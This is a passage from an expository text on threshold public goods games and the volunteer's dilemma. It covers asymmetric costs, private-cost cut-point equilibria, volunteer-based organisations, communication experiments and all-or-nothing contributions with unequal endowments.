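In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, Ada and Ben each participate half the time. Ada's expected payoff is 2.5 and Ben's is 0.5, though each would get 3 if both always participated.

A pure equilibrium still exists when households have different benefit functions, provided that every household's added benefits fall as participation grows. Let each household's limit be the largest number of participants, itself included, at which it would still want to take part, and let s be the largest number for which at least s households have limits of s or more. If the s households with the highest limits take part, none of them wants to leave, and no other household wants to become participant s + 1. A pure equilibrium also exists if added benefits rise for every household.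 If no households take part at first and each joins when it becomes worthwhile, none will regret joining as more arrive, so the process must stop at an equilibrium.

If everyone benefits from everyone's participation, a computer can quickly find a pure equilibrium or show that none exists, even with mixed shapes, by checking each possible number of participants in turn. *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* proves that the same problem is NP-complete on a network, where agents benefit only from what their neighbours do. This means that a proposed equilibrium can be checked quickly, but no known method can find one quickly on every large network.

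The proof builds a game from a known hard problem: finding k points in a network with no two of them linked. Each agent wants to participate only if none of its neighbours does, so no two participants can be neighbours. One extra agent is linked to everyone and wants to participate only if between 1 and k − 1 of the others do. If too few agents participate, the extra agent joins, its neighbours all quit, and then it quits too. The game can reach a pure equilibrium only if at least k unlinked agents participate, so a fast way to tell whether such an equilibrium exists would also solve the original problem.

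The problem is easy again on networks without loops, where each agent can pass its neighbour a short table of best responses. On a general network, it remains hard even when all agents have the same cost and benefit function, unless each new participant adds at least as much benefit as the one before.

### The dearer agent volunteers more often

In the blocked-drain example, one report is enough and each household gains 10 once the drain is clear. Suppose there are only two households, and reporting costs Ada 2 and Ben 6. In one pure equilibrium only Ada reports, and the total payoff is 18. In the other only Ben reports, and the total payoff is 14. There is also a mixed equilibrium.

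Ada gets 8 if she reports. If she leaves it to Ben, she gets 10 whenever he reports, so her expected payoff is 10 times his probability of reporting. She is indifferent when that probability is 0.8. Ben gets 4 by reporting, so he is indifferent when Ada reports with probability 0.4. When both are indifferent, Ben therefore reports twice as often as Ada, although his cost is three times hers.

This happens because each household's probability of reporting has to keep the other indifferent. Reporting costs Ada so little that she will leave it to Ben only if he is very likely to do it. If her cost fell from 2 to 1, she would still report with probability 0.4, and his probability would rise to 0.9. With her cost at 2, the drain stays blocked 12 per cent of the time, and the expected total is 12, lower than in either pure equilibrium.

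Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, derived the general version. In a mixed equilibrium, agent i is indifferent when the chance that all the others stay out equals cᵢ/vᵢ, where vᵢ is the agent's own benefit. Solving these conditions together gives

1 − pᵢ = (vᵢ/cᵢ) × [(c₁/v₁)(c₂/v₂)…(cₙ/vₙ)]^(1/(n−1)).

The term in square brackets is the same for every agent, so the agent with the lowest cost relative to its benefit is the most likely to stay out. Diekmann illustrates this with three bystanders, only one of whom can swim, who see someone drowning. In the mixed equilibrium, the two who can't swim are more likely to jump in than the one who can.

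For larger groups, the formula can give a probability above 1. Suppose the benefit is 10, three agents have a cost of 2, and three have a cost of 6. Each low-cost agent would have to stay out with probability 1.4, so the six agents cannot all mix. Instead, there is an equilibrium that fits common sense, in which the high-cost agents always stay out and each low-cost agent volunteers with probability 0.55.

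The two-household equilibrium is also hard to sustain if the households adjust separately. If Ben's probability of reporting fell to 0.7, Ada would do better by always reporting, and Ben would then do better by never reporting.

#### Equilibria in cost order

Kalandrakis (2005), in *On Participation Games with Complete Information*, proved that at least one equilibrium always exists in which agents with higher costs are no more likely to participate than agents with lower costs. The theorem covers elections in which two groups of voters compete and each voter decides whether to turn out. Members of a group gain the same from winning and differ only in their costs. A threshold good without refunds is the special case in which one group has no members.

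The proof considers only combinations of probabilities that are already in cost order. A rule raises an agent's probability if its chance of being pivotal makes participation worthwhile and lowers it if not, but never raises it above the probability of the agent with the next lower cost. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some combination unchanged. In that combination, the ceiling does not hold back any agent that would gain by participating more. An agent at the ceiling has the same probability as the next lower-cost agent, and therefore the same chance of being pivotal. If the lower-cost agent has no reason to raise its probability, the higher-cost agent has none either.

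The same result is easier to prove for public goods. If the k agents with the lowest costs all have costs of at most v, they can form a team while everyone else stays out. Otherwise, it is an equilibrium for nobody to participate. Both outcomes are in cost order. With the drain, Ada reports and Ben never does. With the bridge, however, an equilibrium in which nobody turns up also satisfies the theorem, so we can't tell from cost order alone whether the group gets its good.

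The theorem also doesn't rule out the equilibrium with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, and another of Kalandrakis's results supports it a little. For almost all costs, every equilibrium of these games survives in some form when agents become slightly uncertain about one another's costs. The odd probabilities therefore don't depend on Ada knowing Ben's cost exactly.

#### Does the paradox go away when more are needed?

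*On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games* (Bolle, 2014) allows agents to differ in importance as well as cost. It replaces the required number of participants, k, with a list of the sets of participants that are enough. Its main example is the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which could take effect only once at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of the relevant carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A large polluter therefore counted for far more than a small one.

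If every agent's benefit exceeds its cost, each smallest sufficient set gives a pure equilibrium, and the exact costs don't matter. In mixed equilibria they do. Suppose the drain needs a report from both households. Ada is then pivotal when Ben reports, so she is indifferent if he does so with probability 0.2, and he is indifferent if she does so with probability 0.6:

| Reports needed | Ada (cost 2) | Ben (cost 6) |
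|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.2 |

When both households are needed, the one with the lower cost is more likely to participate. Bolle presents this as the normal case and the volunteer's dilemma as the exception. Bolle's rule is that if two equally important agents could belong to the same smallest sufficient set, the one with the lower ratio of cost to benefit participates more often.

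That is too general. Suppose three agents have costs of 2.2, 2.6 and 2.9, each gains 10 if the good is provided, and any two can provide it. Any two agents then form a smallest sufficient set. The game has these two mixed equilibria, among others:

| Cost | Low participation | High participation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 20% | 80% |
| 2.6 | 15% | 85% |
| 2.9 | 10% | 90% |
| **Chance of provision** | **6%** | **94%** |

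In both equilibria, each agent's chance of being pivotal equals its cost divided by 10. The agent with the lowest cost participates most often in the first equilibrium and least often in the second.

Comparing the lowest-cost agent with the highest-cost one shows why. Both face the agent in the middle, so their chances of being pivotal differ only because each also faces the other. For both to be indifferent, the lowest-cost agent must have the smaller chance of being pivotal. When participation is low, an agent is less likely to be pivotal if its partners are unlikely to take part, so the highest-cost agent must be less likely to take part than the lowest-cost one. When participation is high, likely partners reduce the chance of being pivotal, and the highest-cost agent must be the more likely of the two to take part. For small differences in cost, the order reverses at the participation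 rate where the chance of being pivotal peaks, (k − 1)/(n − 1). The paradox therefore affects the high-participation equilibria that Nöldeke and Peña studied, unless every agent is needed.

Bolle doubts that implausibility is a good reason to reject a particular mixed equilibrium. Some agents, such as members of parliament under party pressure, may lose from a project yet have private reasons to support it. The equilibrium conditions depend only on the ratio of cost to benefit, so they are the same for these agents as for those who gain, and any rule that looks sensible for one group will look odd for the other. On this view, one should either accept the odd probabilities or give up on mixed equilibria altogether.

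Bolle also found that groups relying on mixed strategies can gain by requiring more participants than the work needs. If everyone must take part, there is an equilibrium in which everyone does, and each agent gets v − c for certain. An agent that mixes under a lower threshold never expects more than that. In Bolle's example, six agents each have a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2.8. Each expects a payoff of 1.48 if two must take part, 0 if three or four must, and 1.8 if all six must. Bolle concludes that a climate treaty should ask little of each country but take effect only when nearly all have joined. Unequal costs limit this advice, because any agent whose cost exceeds its benefit can block the project, as the three high-cost households do in the stream example. Bolle therefore wants only countries that gain on balance to sign.

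### What people do when costs differ

Diekmann designed the 1993 experiment to test whether people follow the mixed equilibrium or leave the job to the player with the lowest cost. Two theories of how players choose among equilibria favour the one in which the lower-cost player volunteers. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who can't talk look for an outcome that stands out, and a difference in cost makes one outcome stand out. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed *risk dominance*, which in a two-player game multiplies what each player would lose by abandoning an equilibrium alone and selects the equilibrium with the larger product. If Ada is to report, she loses 8 by not reporting and Ben loses 6 by reporting as well, so the product is 48. If Ben is to report, he loses 4 by not reporting and Ada loses 2 by reporting as well, so the product is 8. The equilibrium in which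 Ada reports is therefore risk dominant, as is always true of the one in which the lower-cost player volunteers.

In Diekmann's experiment, 328 students at the University of Mannheim each made a single decision on a questionnaire. A volunteer produced 100 points, worth 10 German marks, for each player. The analysis left out 27 students who had misunderstood the payoffs. These are the results for pairs:

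| Own cost | Other player's cost | Volunteers, mixed equilibrium | Volunteers, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 95% |
| 20 | 80 | 20% | 84% |
| 40 | 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 61% |
| 50 | 40 | 60% | 45% |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 19% |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 7% |

Whenever costs differed, the player with the lower cost volunteered more often, the opposite of what the mixed equilibrium predicts. A wide gap in costs nearly determined who volunteered, while a narrow one left both players unsure. The pure equilibria are the same for every gap in the table, so the players were using the difference in cost to decide who should act.

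The results for groups of five are much less clear. When all costs were 50, 28 per cent of players volunteered. A player with a cost of 40, in a group where the other four had a cost of 50, volunteered 30 per cent of the time, so having the lowest cost made almost no difference. Players with a cost of 50 who knew that one of the others had a cost of 40 volunteered 56 per cent of the time, when they should have left it to that person. Diekmann suspected a fluke, which is possible with about 27 people in that condition. The students also had no real partners and no chance to learn.

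Healy and Pate (2018), in *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment*, removed both limitations. They had 144 students in California play 24 rounds with new partners each time. A volunteer earned everyone in the group $1, and volunteering cost either $0.20 or $0.60, which are Ada's and Ben's costs on a smaller scale. In the sessions where players knew one another's costs, those in pairs volunteered at these rates:

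| Own cost | Other player's cost | Volunteers, mixed equilibrium | Volunteers, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.60 | 40% | 92% |
| $0.20 | $0.20 | 80% | 51% |
| $0.60 | $0.60 | 40% | 37% |
| $0.60 | $0.20 | 80% | 16% |

Pairs did better when one player's cost was three times the other's than when both had the low cost, because the unequal costs made it clear who should volunteer. If the players decided independently at these rates, an unequal pair would have no volunteer about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for a low-cost pair. The unequal pair would earn about $1.59 a round and the low-cost pair $1.32.

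In groups of six with three players at each cost, 53 per cent of the low-cost players and 6.5 per cent of the high-cost players volunteered. These rates are close to the equilibrium in which low-cost players volunteer with 55 per cent probability and high-cost players never do. The difference in cost led most high-cost players to stay out, but it did not settle which of the three low-cost players should volunteer, so they faced an ordinary volunteer's dilemma among themselves.

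Later work agrees that differences help, but not that they always decide the outcome. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, applied the game to punishing people who break a norm, and found that unequal groups can overcome the tendency to leave it to others. Diekmann had conjectured that players are more likely to settle on the equilibrium in which the player with the lower cost volunteers when that equilibrium is risk dominant. *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, by Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, re-examined this conjecture and found that it does not necessarily hold. Healy and Pate cite an experiment by Hillenbrand and Winter in which volunteering cost either 4 or 5 euros for a benefit of 10, and the lower cost did not make people more likely to volunteer. Each participant decided only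 once and saw only one cost, and a one-euro difference may have been too small to notice.

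## Costs that only their bearer knows

In the experiments with unequal costs, the experimenters told players both costs, so the players could use the difference to decide who should act. But Ada has only a rough idea of what a day's work costs people like Ben, and he might exaggerate if she asked him.

Economists model private costs by drawing each agent's cost at random and showing it to that agent alone, while everyone knows the distribution it came from. A strategy specifies whether an agent participates at each cost they might have. In a *Bayesian equilibrium*, each agent's strategy is a best response to the other agents' strategies, given how their costs are distributed. Ada only has to work out how likely Ben is to have a cost at which he participates, not what his cost is.

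### The cut-point equation

Ada's expected gain from participating in a threshold game is, as before, v times her chance of being pivotal. If costs are independent, this chance depends on the other agents' plans and not on her own cost. She should therefore participate if her cost is below this expected gain, her cut-point, and stay out if it is above.

Let F(c) be the probability that an agent's cost is at most c. If everyone uses the same cut-point c\*, each agent participates with probability F(c\*), and the cut-point has to satisfy

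c\* = v × C(n − 1, k − 1) F(c\*)ᵏ⁻¹(1 − F(c\*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The right-hand side is v times the chance of being pivotal, as in the game with equal costs, but with F(c\*) in place of p. Now only an agent whose cost is exactly c\* is indifferent between participating and not. Everyone else has a strict preference, so nobody needs to randomise, and those who participate always have lower costs than those who don't. The odd equilibrium in which Ben reports the blocked drain more often than Ada because his cost is higher does not arise when all agents share a cut-point.

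Suppose there are two agents, v is 0.6, and any cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so that F(c) = c. If one participant is enough, an agent is pivotal when the other stays out, and the equation is

c\* = 0.6(1 − c\*),

which gives a cut-point of 0.375. At least one of them participates 61 per cent of the time. If they knew each other's costs, they could get the good whenever either cost was below 0.6, which is 84 per cent of the time. The difference comes from agents with costs between 0.375 and 0.6, who would do the job if they were sure the other wouldn't.

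If the good needs both agents, each is pivotal when the other participates, and the equation becomes c\* = 0.6c\*, whose only solution is zero. To see why, suppose Ben plans to participate at any cost up to 0.6. Ada's help then matters 60 per cent of the time, so she should participate only at costs up to 0.36. Ben should then participate only at costs up to 0.216, Ada only at costs up to 0.13, and so on until neither participates. Yet 36 per cent of the time both costs are below 0.6, and both agents would gain if both participated.

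A refund solves this problem, as it did at the stream when the bridge needed every household. Ada and Ben can then both safely participate at any cost up to 0.6, and they get the good in the full 36 per cent of cases. *Profit-Maximizing Sale of a Discrete Public Good* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2008) describes a similar equilibrium, called "halvesies", for two people whose *benefits* are private and who can give any amount of money. Each pays half the price if the good is worth at least that much to her, and otherwise pays nothing. The game has a great many other equilibria, so a refund makes joint contribution possible but doesn't guarantee it.

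#### Larger groups that need one volunteer

With equal costs, the chance of finding a volunteer falls as the group grows. With private costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and v still at 0.6, it rises:

| Group size | Cut-point | Chance of at least one volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 61% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 79% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 95% |

Each agent is still less willing to act in a larger group, but a larger group is more likely to include somebody for whom acting costs almost nothing. For other distributions, the chance of success need not rise steadily with group size, but *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) shows that each member's expected payoff always does. In a very large group, every member can expect what someone with the lowest possible cost would get by doing the job alone. If no cost could be below 0.3, each member would expect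 a payoff of 0.3, and half the time nobody would volunteer.

### Thresholds that grow with the group

The footbridge needs three of the five households. Suppose their costs are private and spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the bridge is worth 8 to each household. If every household with a cost up to 5 turned out, each would be pivotal 37.5 per cent of the time. That chance is worth 3, so households with costs between 3 and 5 would do better to stay at home. If only households with costs up to 3 turned out, the chance of being pivotal would be worth only 2.1. The cut-point keeps falling, as it did with two agents, until nobody turns out, although the bridge is worth 40 to the group and three days' work costs 15 on average.

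The number of participants needed, k, usually grows with the size of the group, n. A demonstration that fills a village square would hardly be noticed in a capital city. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) ask how quickly k can rise with n before voluntary participation fails. In their model, costs are independent and can be arbitrarily close to zero, the highest possible cost is above v, and v stays the same as the group grows.

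If the number of participants required for success, k, grows more slowly than n^(2/3), where n is the size of the group, there are equilibria in which the chance of success approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. If k grows faster than n^(2/3), then beyond some finite group size nobody participates in any equilibrium with a common cut-point, not even members whose costs are tiny. Because n^(2/3) is 100 for a thousand agents and 10,000 for a million, the required share has to fall as the group grows. A threshold that rises with the square root of n grows slowly enough, but one fixed at a share of the group, even 1 per cent, grows too fast. Even when k grows slowly enough, success is not assured, because nobody participating is still an equilibrium whenever k is above 1.

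#### Where the two-thirds comes from

The group has a good chance of success only if the share of agents with costs below the cut-point is at least about k/n. When that share is small, it is roughly proportional to the cut-point, so the cut-point must also be at least of order k/n.

The cut-point also equals v times the chance of being pivotal. If about k agents are expected to turn out, the actual number typically varies by about √k in either direction. The probability is spread over that range, so the chance of any exact number is at most of order 1/√k.

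Both conditions can hold only if k/n is at most a constant times 1/√k. Multiplying both sides by n√k gives that k^(3/2) is at most that constant times n, so k is at most another constant times n^(2/3).

The constant depends on v and on how common low costs are. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and v is 0.6, unorganised participation is possible up to a threshold of roughly 40 in a group of a thousand (4 per cent) and 3,900 in a group of a million (0.4 per cent).

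The result would be different if some people liked taking part. If 5 per cent of agents take part for pleasure, any large group that needs less than 5 per cent of its members to take part will almost certainly succeed. Many participants in the volunteering experiments behaved as if they liked taking part.

### Why drawing lots isn't enough

An obvious remedy is to choose the participants by lot. In Battaglini and Palfrey's example, a community event needs three of ten members to give up an afternoon. The event is worth 0.5 to each member, and an afternoon can cost a member anything from 0 to 1. Before the names are drawn, even a member with a cost of 1 has reason to support the draw, because her 30 per cent chance of being chosen makes her expected cost 0.3, which is less than her benefit of 0.5.

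A member may refuse to go after she is drawn. If her cost is 0.8, she would gain a benefit of only 0.5 by going, so she refuses, as does anyone else with a cost above 0.5. If costs are evenly spread, a willing member has only a one-in-four chance that both of the others are willing too. Going is then worth just 0.125 to her, so she should refuse if her cost is any higher, and the scheme breaks down.

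Battaglini and Palfrey use the term *obedience* for the condition that an agent must find it in its interest to follow the organisation's recommendation after hearing it. Much of the earlier theory left this condition out and required only that agents report their costs honestly and expect to gain when they sign up. Those requirements are enough for an organisation that can enforce its decisions, but a residents' committee, a protest movement or a group of sovereign states can usually only ask its members to comply.

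### An organisation of volunteers

Battaglini and Palfrey show how a group can coordinate without paying or forcing anyone. In what they call a volunteer-based organisation, each member first says whether they are willing to work. If fewer than k members volunteer, the organisation calls the project off and nobody bears a cost. If k or more volunteer, it picks exactly k of them by lot and asks only them to work.

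Obedience is now easy to satisfy. A volunteer who is chosen knows that exactly k − 1 others are taking part, so the good depends on her, and she takes part because her cost is below v. A member who isn't chosen has no reason to take part, because the project either has enough people without her or isn't happening.

Honesty is harder, since a willing member may pretend to be unwilling and hope that the lottery picks someone else, at the risk of leaving the group one volunteer short. At the stream, with costs between 0 and 10 and a bridge worth 8, suppose each of the other four households volunteers half the time. Ada's offer decides whether there is a bridge only if exactly two of them volunteer, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time, so volunteering brings her an expected benefit of 3. The organisation will certainly call on her if exactly two others volunteer. Her chance of being called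 is three in four if three others volunteer and three in five if all four do, so overall she has a 60 per cent chance of having to work. She should volunteer if 0.6 times her cost is at most 3, which means at any cost up to 5. Half of all households have a cost that low, which matches the assumption about the others, so 5 is the equilibrium cut-point.

The five households now get their bridge half the time, compared with never when they decided separately. Each expects a payoff of 3.25. Because they never waste work on a failed attempt or send a fourth helper, households volunteer at costs that would otherwise have kept them at home. In the community event example, with costs spread evenly, the cut-point is about 0.26, and the event also takes place about half the time.

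The organisation could make a bridge more likely by requiring more volunteers than it needs. If it insisted on four volunteers and then sent only three, each volunteer would have some chance of staying at home, so the cut-point would rise from 5 to about 7.1 and the chance of a bridge to 55 per cent. But the expected total payoff would hardly change, because the volunteers would have higher costs on average. And if exactly three households volunteered, the organisation would have to turn them away, even though they could have built the bridge.

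#### What it achieves as the group grows

Suppose the project always needs a fifth of the members, v is 0.8, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. These are the chances of success that follow from Battaglini and Palfrey's equations:

| Members | Participants needed | Unorganised | Volunteer-based organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 68% | 79% |
| 80 | 16 | 0% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0% | under 1% |

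The organisation makes the biggest difference in the group of 80. In very large groups, about 17 per cent of members volunteer, but the project needs 20 per cent. The larger the group, the less likely it is that turnout will reach 20 per cent by chance.

The decline is much slower if the required share shrinks as the group grows. In another of Battaglini and Palfrey's examples, the threshold is 0.2 times n^0.85, or about 18 people out of 200 and 500 out of 10,000. An unorganised group fails completely once it has 200 members, while an organised one still succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time with over 10,000.

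Even so, the exponent of 0.85 is above two-thirds, so the organised group's chance of success also eventually approaches zero. Organisation does not change the two-thirds threshold because it reduces a volunteer's expected cost only by the chance that the group won't need her. When the number of volunteers is close to k, the group needs each of them at least about half the time. Volunteering therefore costs about half as much as participating without an organisation, but halving the cost cannot make up for a chance of being pivotal that keeps shrinking relative to the required share.

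Battaglini and Palfrey prove that no other scheme relying on honest reports and voluntary obedience can move the border. For large groups, asking members for their exact costs achieves almost nothing more than asking whether they will volunteer.

They also consider when a group would set up an organisation if running one costs each member a fixed amount. A very large group never does, because the expected gain per member is too small. This gives a different basis for Olson's contrast between small, effective groups and large, ineffective ones. As a group grows past the largest size at which organising is worthwhile, its chance of success drops suddenly. The model assumes that everyone belongs to the organisation once it exists, whereas in Dixit and Olson's bargaining model agents can stay out and free-ride on those who join.

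#### More time

Participants in protests and treaties usually decide at different times whether to join. In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (2024), Battaglini and Palfrey let agents join at any time. Those who join bear the cost immediately and can't recover it, while those who wait can see how many have joined so far.

If one participant is enough, the agents with the lowest costs act first, and the cut-point gradually rises towards v. Somebody eventually acts as long as anyone has a cost below v, so the only loss is delay. If the good needs more participants, each new one brings the group closer to the required number. But each period in which nobody joins is evidence that the remaining agents have high costs. Participation can therefore stop permanently before the group reaches that number, even when enough agents have costs below v to reach it.

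Participation always has a positive chance of starting, an improvement on a single decision in which nobody moves. As the group grows without limit, though, the extra time makes no difference. The border between success and failure is the same, although Battaglini and Palfrey state it in terms of whether the required share k/n shrinks faster or slower than the cube root of 1/n. Very large groups succeed immediately or not at all. On the failing side, the proof shows that an honest and obedient organisation could reproduce the payoffs of any equilibrium of the longer game, so the longer game can't do better than the best such organisation.

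#### Organisations that can compel

If the organisation can make members carry out its decisions, the simple draw works, and the community event takes place every time because the three people chosen have to go. In general, with a highest possible cost of 1, every member gains on average from a compulsory draw as long as the required share k/n is below v. A country that needs 1 per cent of its citizens for a project worth 0.5 to each could therefore always succeed by conscription, while a large enough country would almost certainly fail with volunteers alone. The draw involves no payments, so the advantage comes entirely from compulsion. Battaglini and Palfrey conclude that very large societies need institutions that can enforce participation, unless the threshold grows so slowly that they need no organisation at all.

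Compulsion harms people such as the member who bears a contribution cost of 0.8 for a benefit of 0.5. She may have favoured the draw beforehand, but having to obey it leaves her worse off.

Some groups can avoid the choice. If v is at least as high as the highest possible cost, nobody who is chosen wants to refuse, and an organisation can guarantee success by announcing who should go. An unorganised group with the same costs and benefits still fails when k grows too fast, because its members can't coordinate. Dividing the work can have a similar effect. If nine of the ten members each gave a third of an afternoon to the community event, none would bear a cost above 0.33 for a benefit of 0.5, and anyone chosen would agree. This works only for tasks that lose little when people split them up, which excludes jobs like holding one end of a beam, where a helper can't leave partway through.

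### Experiments with private costs

The experiments have used much smaller groups, usually of three people with a threshold of two. When costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and v is 0.6, the cut-point in this game is only 0.17, and the group gets the good 7 per cent of the time. A volunteer-based organisation would raise the cut-point to 0.47 and the chance of success to 45 per cent, so players can gain a lot from talking.

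In *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991) gave each of three players an endowment whose value only that player knew. If two of them gave theirs up, all three received a benefit. A contributor lost her whole endowment, so its value was her private cost of contributing. In one version, the players decided at the same time. In the other, they could first send a yes-or-no message. Such messages are called *cheap talk* because they are free to send and don't commit the sender to anything.

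Without messages, the results strongly supported the equilibrium model. The theory did better here than in the experiments with equal costs, perhaps because a cut-point is an easier rule to follow than a particular probability. With messages, the results were mixed. Players responded strongly to the messages they received, but the messages they sent showed less of a pattern, and a "yes" is useful to the others only if players with high costs tend to say "no".

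In a later experiment, Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2017, *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games*) varied how much players could say before deciding whether to contribute. The groups again had three members, a threshold of two and private costs. Players exchanged yes-or-no messages, chose from a longer list of numerical messages, or chatted freely. Agranov's *Communication in Games* describes the restricted messages as statements of an intention to contribute or of a cost threshold. Only free chat significantly increased efficiency, raising it to the theoretical limit for players who tell the truth only when that is in their interest.

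One likely reason is that players can't assign roles through simultaneous messages. If all three say "yes", they have one volunteer too many and no way to decide who should stay out. A volunteer-based organisation uses a lottery to decide this, and players who can chat can agree on it themselves. The threshold also makes honesty easier. When two contributions are enough, nobody gains from persuading a third person to give, whereas if every contribution added to the benefit, each player would want to say whatever got the others to give the most.

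Free conversation also helped in a two-player experiment by Hu and colleagues (2020), which Agranov reviews. The players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, and only the player herself knew how much more she valued her preferred outcome. Players tended to exaggerate, but free-form messages still raised coordination to 85 per cent and nearly doubled payoffs, a much better result than with restricted messages.

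In an experiment by Feldhaus and Stauf (2016), one member of a group of three could announce whether she would volunteer for a job that needed only one person. Most announced that they wouldn't, and one of the others usually stepped in. Letting her speak made the group more likely to find a volunteer, but all the gain went to her.

Repeated play can replace communication when everyone knows that the players are alike. Riyanto and Roy (2017) had groups of three play a threshold game over several rounds without communicating. Players with equal endowments took turns providing the good, but players seldom did so when endowments were private.

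Nobody has yet tested volunteer-based organisations in the large groups for which the theory makes its most striking predictions. Most experiments with communication have used known costs or only a few players, and three people can agree on who should contribute far more easily than ten thousand can.

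## Unequal endowments when contributing is all or nothing

On the path, Ben's day of work does as much good as Ada's even if he gives up more to do it. Other goods depend on contributions of different sizes. Suppose a town will open a museum if its residents donate enough of their art collections. One household owns nine paintings, another owns two, and nobody wants to break up a collection. The larger collection would do more for the museum, but its owner would also give up more.

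*Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (Chen, Tao and Yu, 2021) models projects like this as a *pivotal participation game*. Each agent i has an endowment eᵢ and gives either all of it or nothing. The project succeeds if the total given, E, reaches a target T. Every agent, giver or not, then receives a reward of mᵢE, where the reward fraction mᵢ is between 0 and 1 and can differ between agents. If the total falls short, nobody receives a reward and the givers lose their endowments.

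An agent's participation cost is therefore its endowment. Once the target is met, the game works like the linear game, because an agent who gives one more unit gets back only mᵢ, which is less than 1. Without a target, nobody would give. Bolle sees the same idea in the Kyoto Protocol. Its ratification rule turned an ordinary public goods game, in which no country contributes, into a threshold game in which some might.

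### When an agent gives

Suppose the others give a total of X. If the project succeeds without Ada, or fails even with her, giving costs her e and brings her at most me, so she keeps her endowment. She considers giving only if she is pivotal, which means that X is below T and X + e is at least T. In that case she receives m(X + e) if she gives and keeps e if she doesn't, so she gives if

m(X + e) ≥ e.

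An agent with a reward fraction of 0.5 therefore gives only if the others together give at least as much as it does. With a fraction of 0.2, the others must give at least four times as much.

In terms of the total raised, a group of givers is a successful equilibrium exactly when every giver i satisfies

max(T, eᵢ/mᵢ) ≤ E < T + eᵢ.

The left-hand side is the agent's floor, the smallest total at which the project succeeds and the reward covers the agent's endowment. The right-hand side is the agent's ceiling, the total at which the project would succeed without the agent's contribution. Nobody outside the group wants to join, because the project already succeeds.

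The only other pure equilibrium is for nobody to give, and it always exists. Even an agent whose endowment exceeds the target would get back only part of what it gave if it acted alone, so no group in this game is privileged in Olson's sense. If such an agent did give, nobody else would need to, so Chen and colleagues conclude that it never gives in equilibrium.

### An indispensable agent who stays out

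In an example from Chen and colleagues, three agents hold 2 each and have reward fractions of 0.2, while a fourth holds 9 and has a fraction of 0.5. The target is 10. If all four contributed, the total would be 15 and the large agent would receive 7.5, less than the 9 it gave, so it stays out. The three small agents have only 6 between them and can't reach the target without it, so they stay out too.

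If everyone contributed, the group would gain, since the rewards would total 16.5 and the endowments total 15. Each small agent would gain 1 and the large agent would lose 1.5, so the small agents could compensate the large agent and still be better off.

If everyone gave, raising the large agent's reward fraction to 0.6 would let it break even. But the small agents would then leave, since the project would succeed without any one of them. Only one small agent can join the large one and still be pivotal. Together they raise 11, so the large agent needs a fraction of at least 9/11, or about 82 per cent, to break even.

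Asking the large agent for less works better. If the project took only 5 of its 9, all four agents could give in equilibrium. The total would be 11, the large agent would receive 5.5 for its 5, and the project would fail if any one of them withheld. Any demand from 4 to just under 6 would also work. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar history. According to Bolle, it was easy to get enough countries to join but hard to cover enough emissions, because some large polluters, notably the United States, did not ratify the treaty. Russia joined after long negotiations and "heavy discounts", and the treaty took effect in 2005.

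### Small givers or large givers

In another example from Chen and colleagues, the target is 12. Ten agents hold 2 each, five hold 5 each, and every reward fraction is 0.35.

| | Agents holding 2 | Agents holding 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 12 | 14.3 |
| Ceiling | 14 | 17 |

Six small agents raise 12 and three large agents raise 15, each total being within that group's limits. No total is within both groups' limits, so no equilibrium includes both small and large agents. For example, two large agents and one small one would raise exactly 12, but each large agent would receive only 4.2 for its contribution of 5. One large agent and five small ones would raise 15, but then any of the small agents could leave without stopping the project.

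The separation depends on the reward fraction. If that fraction were 0.4, the floor for large agents would fall to 12.5, and one large agent could join four small ones to raise 13.

Each kind of agent would rather the other kind gave. A small agent ends with 4.2 if it is one of six small givers, and with 7.25 if three large agents give instead. A large agent ends with 5.25 if it gives, barely more than the 5 it started with, and with 9.2 if the small agents give. The agents therefore have to settle both which kind gives and which individuals do. Unequal endowments also make coordination harder when players can choose how much to give. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) found that such groups reached a threshold less often.

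Both kinds of equilibrium fall far short of what the group could gain. Each unit given returns 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 to the group, a net gain of 4.25. The group gains 51 if six small agents give and 63.75 if three large ones do, but it would gain 191.25 if all fifteen gave. A target of 45, the sum of all the endowments, would make full participation an equilibrium, since every agent would then be pivotal and would receive 15.75. Bolle found the same advantage in requiring everyone to take part, and the drawback is also the same, because a single refusal would stop the project. Full participation is also an equilibrium only if every agent's floor is within reach, which is not true for the agent holding 9 in the previous example.

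### Why it is hard to tell whether a project can succeed

Each added agent doubles the number of possible groups of givers, so thirty agents can form more than a billion. Chen and colleagues prove that deciding whether at least one of these groups is a successful equilibrium is NP-complete, as is deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists on a network.

Their proof converts partition, a problem known to be hard, into a game. In the version they use, the task is to decide whether exactly half of an even number of positive whole numbers add up to half the total. The answer is yes for 1, 2, 3 and 4, because 1 + 4 = 5, and no for 1, 2, 3 and 8, because no pair adds up to 7.

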